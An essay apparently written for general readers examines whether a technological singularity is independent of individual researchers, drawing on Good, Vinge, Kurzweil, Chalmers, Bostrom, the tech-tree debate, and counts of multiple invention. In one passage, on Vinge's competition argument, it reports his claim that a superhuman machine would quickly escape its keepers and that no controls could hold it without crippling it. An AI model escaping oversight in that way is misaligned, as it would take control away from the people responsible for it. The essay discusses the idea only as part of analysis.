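# Would a technological singularity come whoever did the work? The evidence from computing, neuroscience and the history of invention

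## What the claim says and what would have to be true

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines more capable than people make technical progress too fast for people to follow or predict. The word has been used in roughly this sense since at least 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled talking with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race" (quoted in Sandberg, 2009, *An overview of models of technological singularity*). Some writers also claim that the singularity is likely whoever does the work. They argue that computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience keep accumulating results and that somebody will always be there to take the next step, so it makes little difference whether any particular researcher, founder or advocate takes part. Whether they are right depends a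 good deal on how one defines "singularity".

### Three meanings of the word

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". This conclusion follows mostly from the definition, and the hard part is building the first such machine. On that point Good argued, without giving a calculation, that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost.

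The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge emphasized the limit of prediction. His *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point at which people must throw out their old models of the world because something with greater-than-human intelligence has started to drive events. He had noticed that science-fiction writers who extrapolated carefully kept running into a future they could not picture, and that this future kept getting closer. He thought the superhuman intelligence could come from AI, from computer networks together with their users, from intimate links between people and computers, or from biological improvement of the brain. Fast technological progress without superhuman intelligence would not count as a singularity, and he suspected that von Neumann had meant only such progress.

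In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles about every decade, so the twenty-first century would hold some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. (Doubling every ten years alone gives a little under 15,000, but Kurzweil also assumed that the acceleration itself speeds up.) His singularity is the part of the progress curve so steep that it looks vertical to people, although the growth rate stays finite. Unlike Vinge, he thought people can say meaningful things about life after the singularity. In another article, *Reinventing humanity*, he called it a future period and linked it to people combining their brains with computers.

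These three ideas often appear together, and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, observed that their modest versions support one another while their strong versions conflict. For example, someone who extends today's computing trends to 2099 assumes that machines smarter than people won't change those trends, which a strong believer in Good's explosion denies. They also assume that people can forecast what such machines will do, which a strong follower of Vinge denies. Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature and found that they fell into the same three main groups. He added that a singularity might be local (one system or small group races ahead) or global (the whole economy speeds up), and might happen on anything from computer timescales to historical ones.

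There is also a mathematically strict sense, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out and then puts aside. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third six months, and the whole infinite series fits into four years:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

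Physics rules out carrying this on for ever, as Chalmers grants. He uses "singularity" for Good's explosion alone.

From here on, "technological singularity" means the period described in the opening sentence. The cause in that definition comes from Good, and the effect on human foresight comes from Vinge. "Intelligence explosion" means only the feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, with each round faster or larger than the last. Kurzweil's curves are evidence about the past, and whether they will continue is a separate question.

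The choice matters more than it used to, because people who run AI companies now say the event has happened. In July 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk posted much the same. *AI singularity explained*, by Harsh Shivam, compares these remarks with one from May, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity only in the "foothills". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that, so far as he knew, none of the speakers had defined the term. He tried some definitions himself and thought they had not been met, because, for instance, people can still switch the systems off and have not merged with them.

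Then in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in a lecture at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank that the singularity had begun. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), he meant a loop in which better AI speeds up discovery and the discoveries allow better AI. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), which relays Reuters, describes the singularity as AI development outpacing human control. These are different claims, since such a loop could exist without AI development outpacing human control.

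### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument that a singularity is likely whoever does the work needs four premises:

1. Research in computing and the sciences of mind keeps adding the prerequisites of human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do it.
2. At each step, enough people have the ability and the funding to take the next one.
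3. The prerequisites suffice for human-level AI.
4. Human-level AI then speeds up progress sharply.

Chalmers argues more simply that there will be AI at human level, soon afterwards AI above it, and soon after that AI far above it. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, disinclination and active prevention, so his conclusion is conditional. The first three premises above break down his first step, and the fourth covers the other two. But premise 2 asserts that people will do the work, which he deliberately left open.

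Two of the prerequisites for premise 1, compute and algorithmic progress, are easy to confuse. Compute is the number of computing operations used to train or run an AI system, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic sums a computer does on decimal numbers). Algorithmic progress is improvement in method. Finding a way to train a model to the same standard with half the operations is as useful as doubling the compute. Chalmers thought in 2010 that software was the biggest bottleneck and that nobody had come close to the right algorithms, so he gave little weight to forecasts that extrapolate hardware. Good believed there was a third prerequisite, a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. Growth in one of these three is only weak evidence about the others.

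Premise 2 requires both money and ability, and Good was pessimistic about the money. He guessed that simulating all the neurons in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars. He thought it unlikely that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes" (a thousandth of one estimate of John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world, or about £100 million), and feared that even this would be hard to raise without first building the machine. How much ability the work requires depends on how much of it is routine. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026), Clark describes most AI research as "meat and potatoes" engineering, such as scaling systems up, debugging them and adjusting settings. If he is right, a great many people could take most of the steps. He makes an exception for paradigm shifts such as the transformer, the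 design behind today's language models, and premise 2 has to hold for those as well.

Most of the philosophical debate is about premise 3. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the emulation would be human-level AI. John Searle and Ned Block objected that an emulation might have no mind. Chalmers answers that one can measure intelligence by outputs alone, which seems enough here, since the pace of progress depends on what the machines produce. Roger Penrose's objection, that the brain relies on quantum processes no algorithm captures, is harder to answer. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build devices that use the same processes. Perhaps they could, but then sixty years of growth in ordinary computing would have brought them less close to human-level AI than it appears.

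Though confident, Vinge described how premise 3 might fail. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power, but a minority conjectured that single neurons do far more than people generally believe. If they were right, the computers of the day might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off because machines would not be able to take over the design work, and he thought there might never be a singularity.

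For premise 4, it is not enough that each machine designs a better one. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more capable, the next manages a 5% improvement, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than its predecessor, but capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. An explosion requires that the improvements not shrink too quickly, a condition Good's definition does not cover. Growth models and evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research both bear on it. Clark gives roughly 60% odds that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to train a more powerful successor with no human involved. Even if that happens, it would not settle how large each improvement would be.

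An argument with four premises is also weaker than it seems when the premises are read one by one. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 41%.

### Three conclusions that people run together

People draw at least three conclusions from premises like these: that no single person is necessary for a singularity, that no coordinated group could prevent one, and that one will happen.

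Suppose twenty firms could each design a bridge across a strait. No particular engineer is necessary, because if one retires, another firm can do the job. But suppose the governments on the two shores refuse permission. Then only the first of the three conclusions is true of the bridge.

Showing that no group could prevent a singularity would also show that no individual is necessary for it, because an indispensable person could prevent it by refusing to do the work. But this would not show that a singularity will happen, since it might be physically impossible. Vinge, who thought competition would defeat any ban, claimed only that if the singularity can happen, it will.

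Premise 2 affects the first two conclusions differently. A large supply of able and funded people makes each of them dispensable, but governments and funders acting together might shrink that supply. Chalmers's "active prevention" would be one way to do so. Evidence that AI research has plenty of spare talent therefore supports the first conclusion but barely affects the case for the second.

### Whether, when and in what form

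"Necessary" is also ambiguous, because a person can affect whether an advance comes at all, when it comes, or what form it takes. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each worked out the calculus, so mathematics would have had it even if one of them had not, but mathematicians still write it largely in Leibniz's notation. This is a case of multiple discovery, in which two or more people or teams independently make the same discovery or invention. The second discovery shows roughly what would have happened without the first.

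A person's replaceability is whether, and how soon, others would have produced the same advance without them. It is a matter of degree, most naturally measured in time. If a rival would have made a discovery six months later, the discoverer brought it forward by six months. The advances that depend on it did not necessarily come sooner too. A six-month delay in finding a method may make no difference if the next step has to wait for faster chips anyway, but it may delay the final result by the full six months if nothing else is holding the work up.

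Form is the easiest of the three to forget and, for a singularity, possibly the most important. Technological determinism is the view that physical constraints and incentives, more than anyone's choices, fix which technologies people build and in what order. It leaves little room for people to influence the form a technology takes. Yet just after calling the singularity inevitable, Vinge wrote that "we are the initiators" and that people have the freedom to set initial conditions. Someone could make no difference to whether human-level AI arrives and still affect who controls it or how safe it is.

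### What could test each premise

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research keeps adding prerequisites | Trends in compute and algorithmic progress; results from brain and mind research | Trends that flatten; brain research that AI builders have no use for |
| 2. Enough people can take the next step | Records of multiple discovery; fields that lost a leading scientist; who else was close to AI's main advances | Major advances with no rival in sight; fields that stall after one death |
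| 3. The prerequisites suffice | Arguments from principle; what AI systems can do; brain emulation | Some kind of intellectual work at which machines keep failing as compute and methods improve |
| 4. Human-level AI speeds up progress sharply | Growth models; measured gains from research effort; AI's contribution to AI research | Improvements that get harder to find faster than AI adds research effort |

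Past attempts to ban or slow a technology are evidence about the second conclusion. They bear on premise 2 only to the extent that they reduced the number of people doing the work. Forecasts are a different sort of evidence, because a forecaster's date combines judgments about all four premises. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has a few years left.

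## Arguments that the outcome does not depend on individuals

Writers who think a singularity would come whoever did the work mostly argue from principle, starting from competition, long trends, what physics allows, or the order in which technologies have to appear. Any of these arguments may leave individuals out without showing that they make little difference.

### Competition

Vinge argues that competition would keep progress going even if every government in the world were in deadly fear of where it led. In his view, every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids such advances at home only ensures that "someone else will get them first". Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the history of such arguments and note that this one was new in 1993. Ten years earlier, Vinge had called the singularity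 inevitable without relying on any claim about human society, and had written that the technical process leading to it was unpredictable and unimportant.

This argument would make every individual dispensable, as well as every government, only if those who want an advance are also able to make it. If only one team knew how to take the next step, its competitors could want the result badly and still not have it, and if the team disbanded, they would have to wait until someone found the method again. Competition probably shortens that wait by drawing in money and people, but Vinge does not estimate by how much.

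Vinge's other views also weaken the argument somewhat. He thought nobody could keep a superhuman machine as a tool. A mind running a million times faster than its keepers would find a way out in a few years of its own time, which is a minute or two of theirs, and any rules strict enough to hold it would make it less capable than its rivals. A government that believed this would see little advantage in building one first, since it could not control the machine. The argument still holds because Vinge applies it to every advance along the way. Each earlier machine is useful to its owner, so competitors can reach the last one a step at a time without ever choosing it. He thought the event might surprise even the researchers who caused it.

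Chalmers heard the same reasoning when he discussed the singularity with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the US government would not try to prevent human-level AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. This is only their opinion, though they belonged to one of the institutions that would be competing.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe worked out when competition should have this effect in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He describes a kind of selection in which societies that adopt technologies that make them richer or stronger tend to outlast other societies, absorb them or get copied by them. Economic and military competition therefore narrows the paths technology can take. Dafoe thinks that people who stress human choice and people who stress technology's own momentum can both be right, depending mostly on the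 scale they consider. Competition may override most individual choices over centuries and many countries, but may not do so in one laboratory over five years. The race to build human-level AI has plenty of competition, but it has few leading firms and might take only years or decades, and the deterministic view has less support at that scale.

### Several routes and several steps

Vinge was also confident because he saw several routes to superhuman intelligence. If AI fails, computer networks, brain–computer interfaces or biology might succeed. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in people.

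Some invented numbers help to test this. Suppose there are three routes, with chances of success of 30%, 20% and 10%, and that they are independent. The chance that all three fail is

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.50

so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50%. That is a big improvement on the best single route.

Now suppose that all three need the same cheap chips, and that the chips have a 60% chance of arriving. To keep each route's overall chance where it was, the chances given the chips must be 50%, 33% and 17%. The chance that at least one route succeeds is then

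0.6 × (1 − ½ × ⅔ × ⅚) ≈ 0.43

The less likely the shared requirement is, the less the extra routes add:

| Chance that the shared requirement is met | Chance that at least one route succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100% (nothing uncertain is shared) | 50% |
| 60% | 43% |
| 40% | 36% |
| 30% | 30% |

In the last row, the best route's only difficulty is the shared requirement, so the other two routes add nothing to the overall chance of success. The arithmetic is the same whether the routes share chips, investors or some unknown fact about intelligence that makes them all harder than they look.

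Vinge's routes have much in common. He says that the first three of his four depend on better computer hardware. Chalmers lists a different set, all of them ways of building AI (direct programming, machine learning, artificial evolution and brain emulation), and admits that every one had proved surprisingly difficult by 2010. We would expect such repeated disappointment if the routes shared an obstacle. But routes can also be substitutes. If money and researchers move to another route when one fails, the chance could be higher than 50%, up to a limit of 60% if no two routes ever succeed together.

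Required steps behave in the opposite way. Five independent steps with a 90% chance each give

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or about 59% for all five. Here a common cause helps. If a single fact about the world settled all five steps at once, the chance of getting through would be 90%.

The source of the 10% chance of failure matters even more. If it is the chance that the only team working on a step gives up or goes wrong, adding a second, independent team that is just as good cuts the chance of failure to 1% at each step and raises the chance of completing all five to about 95%. If it is instead the chance that the step is physically impossible, adding teams makes no difference. Having many able researchers therefore protects against the loss of any one of them, but not against an obstacle that would stop them all.

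### Accelerating returns

Kurzweil set out his law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and in a 2001 essay. In the essay, he argues that technology continues biological evolution by other means. Each stage produces better methods, which people use to create the next stage, so progress grows exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, so the growth rate itself rises. Any one method follows an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens out. When a method is exhausted, a new one replaces it and the overall exponential growth continues. He counts at least four such changes of method in the history of computing.

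Kurzweil mentions individuals only briefly. He writes that every point on his curves represents "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", and finds it remarkable that such chaotic processes produce such smooth trends. This suggests that overall progress can be predictable even if individual inventors aren't, much as a life insurer can't say which customers will die next year but has a good idea how many will. The inference works better if progress is the sum of many small, independent contributions than if most of it comes from a few large ones.

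The curve may also be smooth because firms plan to a schedule, in which case they could perhaps keep to a different one. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac of IBM, who contended that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was no more than "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil answers that computing was already growing exponentially decades before there were chips. One industry's plans are therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend, though they might explain part of it.

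His essay includes a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power one can buy for a fixed sum, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. Together these give

dW/dt = kW

where k is a constant, and the solution is exponential growth. If spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially, the equation becomes dW/dt = kNW, and even the growth rate grows exponentially. (The formula Kurzweil prints for this second case in fact describes slower growth, but his equations do give the result he wants.)

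The model has no variable for researchers. Kurzweil assumes that somebody will always turn computing power into knowledge at the same rate, which is roughly what anyone who thinks researchers are replaceable needs to show. The result is also sensitive to that rate. If knowledge accumulated in proportion to the square root of computing power, W would eventually grow only as the square of time, not exponentially.

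Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, objects that anything subject to competition eventually meets limits, so apparent exponential growth is the early part of an S-curve. The two are hard to tell apart early on, since a standard S-curve that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential it started out following. Modis's own forecasts have not been especially accurate. According to Fisher and Severini, he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected use to level off at about 72%, but about 92% of Americans are now online. They also report that the historian Henry Adams formulated a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the doubling of coal extraction, and later predicted that progress would look like a straight line to infinity by 2025. Coal extraction stopped doubling at that pace long ago.

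Kurzweil would say that another source of power took over from coal, and a replacement often does appear. But he claims that his law of accelerating returns applies to all of technology, and passenger travel fits it poorly. Travel got faster as people moved from horses to trains, then to propeller aircraft and jets, but airliners today fly no faster than they did around 1970. People study the growth curves of computing partly because new methods did keep arriving in that field.

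Kurzweil gave a more practical version of his view in a talk, saying that most inventors fail because the market conditions they need are not in place at the right time. This seems right, but it shows only that good conditions are necessary. Showing that they are enough, and that an inventor always turns up when they arrive, would take different evidence. A press profile, *Kurzweil's law* (2001), said his next book would argue that accelerating change is "unstoppable". The model gives little support for that claim, since one of its variables is how much people decide to spend.

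### Capacities and defeaters

Chalmers bases his argument on what people and machines have the capacity to create, rather than on extrapolating a curve. By his definition, a person or machine with a capacity will exercise it given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. He uses the term "defeater" for anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems. Disasters and resource shortages are situational defeaters, while disinclination and active prevention are motivational ones.

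Chalmers supports the first step of his argument, that there will be human-level AI, with an argument from evolution as well as the one from brain emulation. Evolution produced human intelligence without any intelligence or foresight, so people, who have some of both, should be able to do it much faster. This may be the best argument from principle that no particular genius is necessary, because evolution had none. Chalmers grants that an opponent could say evolution needed extraordinary luck. Its success on Earth doesn't rule this out, since on a planet where it failed there would be nobody to wonder about it. Evolution also took billions of years, so people could be much faster and still take a very long time.

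Chalmers's second step, to AI above human level, depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve. Machine learning would probably qualify, but brain emulation alone does not, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. The third step, to AI far above human level, depends on a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations would multiply intelligence by more than a hundred. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious threat to this step. He also notes that machines might keep getting better at programming, for example, without getting much better at science or anything else people care about.

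Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the other two. In 2010 he thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

A listener at one of Chalmers's talks complained, in a piece on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, that "absent defeaters" meant absent anything that might get in the way, and that Chalmers had refused to define his terms. The first complaint would be serious if it were true of the paper, since "it will happen unless something stops it" is true of almost anything. But the paper rules out that reading. If a law of physics made human-level AI impossible, people would never have had the capacity to build it, so the law would count against the argument and not as a defeater. The paper also roughly defines each level of AI.

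The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) makes the fairer point that Chalmers's argument shows AI far above human level to be "likely, but not quite inevitable", and that how likely such AI is depends on how likely the defeaters are. Chalmers does not estimate their probability. He says the most likely ones are motivational, though he doubts whether active prevention could succeed indefinitely. His argument therefore leaves human choice as the most likely obstacle to a singularity.

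An individual can affect whether a singularity happens without working on AI. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. If there was even a small chance of nuclear war, Petrov may have done more for the arrival of a singularity than most computer scientists, by helping to avoid a catastrophe that could have prevented it.

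### Whatever can be built

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is the most general claim of this type. It holds that unless scientific and technological efforts effectively stop, people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. This implies that human-level AI, if possible, will come at some point, whoever works on it.

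Bostrom recognized two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or research might continue in general while people never develop one particular technology that they could have developed. A lasting, selective ban would be an example of the second, so using the conjecture to prove that bans fail is circular. Fisher and Severini point out that in the same paper Bostrom made a "posthuman" future depend on current trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible, both of which he thought likely but not guaranteed.

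The conjecture also gives no date, so it is consistent with one person delaying human-level AI by three hundred years. If replaceability depends on how soon others would have done the same work, the conjecture implies only that they would have done it eventually.

### The order of technologies

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further in *The future of AI is already written*, arguing that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They argue that people discover the "tech tree" rather than design it. The term comes from strategy games, where it means a chart of which technologies a player needs before others become available. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Its conclusion is about full automation rather than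 a singularity, but AI that could do all human work would meet most definitions of human-level AI.

The first argument is that inventions have prerequisites. Nobody could build a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. This is surely right, but prerequisites often leave open which invention comes next. Ten inventions that each need only electricity could arrive in 3,628,800 different orders. Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a point-by-point reply to the essay, gives a more realistic example: people need computer networks before they can attack or defend them, but nothing in principle makes the tools for attack come first.

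Barnett and colleagues use two kinds of historical evidence to argue that inventions come soon after their prerequisites, not merely that they cannot come before them. The first is multiple discovery. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Showing how common such cases are requires counting them. The second is convergence between isolated societies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, gridded cities, currency, tax officials and a standing army.

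Drago offers the wheel as a counterexample, though Barnett and colleagues list it among the inventions that separate civilizations made independently. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago thinks that is wrong, because people can push a wheelbarrow, and the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo on the llamas' backs. He also cites Roman concrete, which people forgot how to make for well over a thousand years.

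The wheel in Mesoamerica is a good test case because people there knew the idea and had roads. A determinist can reply that wheels must not have been much use there, and given the terrain, perhaps they weren't. But if the only evidence for this is that nobody adopted them, no case could ever count against determinism. Drago makes the same complaint about the essay as a whole, that it judges a technology's usefulness by whether people developed it.

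Even leaving the wheel aside, the Aztec comparison supports both sides. The Aztecs and the societies of Eurasia converged on many things, but the Aztecs had no iron tools or ocean-going ships, which people in Eurasia had used for thousands of years. Someone can accept that sort of determinism and still think that almost everything about this century is open.

Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim to address apparent counterexamples. They attribute restraint over nuclear power to good substitutes, and restraint over human cloning to the long wait for its benefits. They conclude that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". This is close to the competition argument of Vinge and Dafoe, and more plausible than the claim about all technologies. But it requires them to show that AI offers such advantages, which they do mostly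 by predicting its effects on growth.

Drago argues that even in energy, their example of a field with substitutes, not all the substitutes appeared by themselves. Governments and investors paid for renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels, to avoid the harm from burning coal and oil. He calls deliberately developing one technology before another "differential technological development", and wants the same for AI tools that assist workers. He also has a stake, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is trying to build such tools. His example is good evidence that people can change the order in which technologies arrive, but weaker evidence that they can prevent one from arriving at all.

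Two of his other objections are weaker than he thinks. He writes that nobody who truly believed a cause was inevitable would need to work for it, so Mechanize's recruiting shows that it doesn't believe automation is inevitable. But a company can think that somebody will automate the economy and still want to be the one that does it, or want it done sooner. (Mechanize does concede that effort affects timing when it invites people to "help accelerate the inevitable".) He also says that AI depends on very few people, and mentions that Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars. But a firm in a close race might pay that much to be six months ahead of its rivals, and the field as a whole might lose much less time than that if the researcher retired.

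Fisher and Severini argue that belief in the inevitability of human-level AI reinforces itself, because people who think it is certain to come have a strong reason to get there first, and their efforts make it more likely. If so, inevitability is harder to treat as a fact about technology, since predictions of it help cause the outcome. The people who spread those predictions may also be less replaceable than their own theory implies.

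Fisher and Severini also think that believers and sceptics are divided by their assumptions about history. Both sides have to decide whether intelligence must be biological, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will overcome the bottlenecks that slow it. Fisher and Severini say science cannot prove an answer to any of these questions. Even if they are right, evidence can make an answer more or less likely, and a good deal of evidence bears on the third question.

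### How many others could do it

None of these arguments supplies a number for how many other people could take the next step, and the answer to whether an individual matters depends heavily on it. Suppose that several teams are working independently on the same problem, and each has a 10% chance of solving it in any given year. The average wait for the first solution is then

1 / (1 − 0.9ⁿ) years

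where n is the number of teams. With ten teams it is about 1.5 years, and the loss of one team adds about five weeks. With two teams it is about 5.3 years, and the loss of one adds nearly five years. If there was only one team to begin with, its loss means that the solution never comes, or at least not until someone else takes up the problem.

Vinge's competitors, Kurzweil's curves and the tech tree of Barnett and colleagues are all compatible with any of these values of n. Because n also differs between fields and decades, a general principle probably could not determine it. One way to estimate n is to examine how often two or more people have made the same invention, and how far apart in time.

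## How often inventions are made more than once

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell applied for a US patent on a telephone, and Elisha Gray's description of one reached the Patent Office a few hours later. Both proposed to transmit speech by varying an electrical resistance. Without Bell, people would probably still have had telephones at about the same time.

Hounshell's *Two Paths to the Telephone* (1980) dates Gray's sketch of his device to three days before the two men filed with the Patent Office, and Bell's to 9 March, more than three weeks after. Both had filed descriptions, but neither had yet built a telephone that carried intelligible speech. Anyone who counts multiple discoveries has to decide whether a description is enough, and such decisions change the count a good deal.

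### Lists and what they leave out

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the best-known list of parallel discoveries in 1922. According to Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks and found 148 from 1420 to 1901. The sociologist Robert Merton had 264 by 1961, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later collected 1,434. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) say in *Is Science Inevitable?* that Simonton spent a decade searching by hand.

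The cases on these lists differ greatly in how close together they came. Ogburn and Thomas have four people discovering sunspots in 1611. They also have five people finding the same method of calculating logarithms, at dates from 1624 to 1806. Losing one of the sunspot observers would have cost astronomy very little time, but the logarithm method waited well over a century for its second discoverer. Even the dates can be doubtful. Kelly writes that Joost Bürgi invented logarithms themselves three years before John Napier and Henry Briggs, who usually get the credit, whereas Ogburn and Thomas put Bürgi six years after them. (Bürgi was slow to publish, which probably explains the difference.)

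A list of multiples also doesn't show how common they are. In his research review *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy points out that such lists show only that several people can have the same idea. Nobody who compiled them began with a full set of discoveries and checked how many had a second discoverer. Simonton's 1,434 cases would be most of science if people had made 2,000 discoveries in all, but a tiny fraction of it if they had made ten million. Barnett and colleagues' evidence that technologies arrive in a fixed order has the same problem, since it is a handful of examples.

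Merton also noted, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others worked on it and failed. He accepted that a discovery made more than once was in a sense inevitable, since if one discoverer had dropped out, another would have made it. But this holds only while enough able people are working on the problem, and he said that nobody knew how many are enough. He warned that a discovery "may become anything but inevitable" if funders who regarded duplicate research as waste paid for only one team per problem.

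Two years earlier, Merton had made the bolder claim, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples. On this view, singletons, the discoveries that only one person or team is known to have made, are what need a special explanation. One of his examples was the physicist and chemist Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again. This is better evidence than most multiples provide, because Cavendish hadn't published those discoveries and others could keep looking. Publication normally ends the search, so the historical record looks the same whether a singleton had ten other potential discoverers or none.

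### Attempts at a rate

To measure how often inventions are made more than once, one has to choose the inventions before looking for rivals. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) took the roughly 190 entries from 1800 to 1970 in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and searched for parallel work on each.

Potter accepted three sorts of parallel work. The weakest was a description of a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. For example, when Bell Labs went to patent the transistor in 1948, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had already filed a patent for a similar idea in 1926, though he almost certainly could not have built one with the materials of the time. Potter also accepted serious attempts that failed, such as Wilhelm Ostwald's effort to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, the approach that later worked for Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch.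 The strongest was a success or near-success, as when seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.

Potter found some kind of parallel work for 105 of the inventions, and parallel successes or near-successes for 72 of these. For the other 33, somebody else had the idea or tried it, but nobody else came close to making it work. The rate did not clearly change between 1800 and 1970, and it was similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and other inventions, although with so few in each group he could easily have missed a moderate difference.

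The studies that Clancy reviews mostly concern ordinary research, and their figures are much lower. In a 1966 survey, 1.2% of academics reported that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, about 2.5% of projects would be scooped. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, provide unusually good data because they deposit nearly every structure in a shared databank, usually before they publish. This let Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein see when two teams had unknowingly worked on closely related proteins. Other researchers looked for new technical terms that several papers on evolutionary medicine introduced in the same year. For patents, Clancy used the proceedings that the US Patent Office opened when two applicants claimed the same invention.

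| What people counted | Size of the sample | Share with more than one discoverer |
|---|---|---|
| Academics' current projects, 1966 | 1,947 academics | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | nearly all in the field | 2.9% |
| New terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 3,488 terms | 5.6% (probably too high) |
| US patents, applications from about 1996 to 2012 | 6.3 million | 0.02% |
| Major inventions, 1800–1970: successes or near-successes | about 190 | 38% |
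| Major inventions, 1800–1970: any parallel work | about 190 | 55% |

The figure for evolutionary medicine is probably too high because it includes authors who used the same new term in two of their own papers. Clancy's overall estimate for scientific papers is 2–3%.

Potter's rate is more than ten times higher, probably in large part because the inventions he counted were more important, as he himself suspects. Far more people wanted steel that did not rust than want the result of a typical paper. Hill and Stein's data support this explanation. The most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group, and papers on proteins that more than one team had studied received 26 citations over five years, against 17 for the rest.

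The counts also depend on how each source defines a repeated invention. The databank records finished work from about the same time, but Potter counts an unworkable patent that came 22 years before the transistor. The patent proceedings count too few rivals, because they include only those who applied for a patent and whose claims overlapped enough for an official to open a case. Historians also write far more about the rivals of famous inventors than about those of obscure ones, so famous inventors would seem to have more rivals even if the numbers were equal.

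Some inventions that appear to have been made more than once may not have been made independently. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanize rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after he had obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked backwards from it. He might not have done so without Goodyear's work. Potter tried to leave out such cases, but he generally believed historians who said that two efforts were independent. Werner von Siemens had access to a publication about Fyodor Pirotsky's electric tram before he built his own, and nobody seems to know whether he used the publication.

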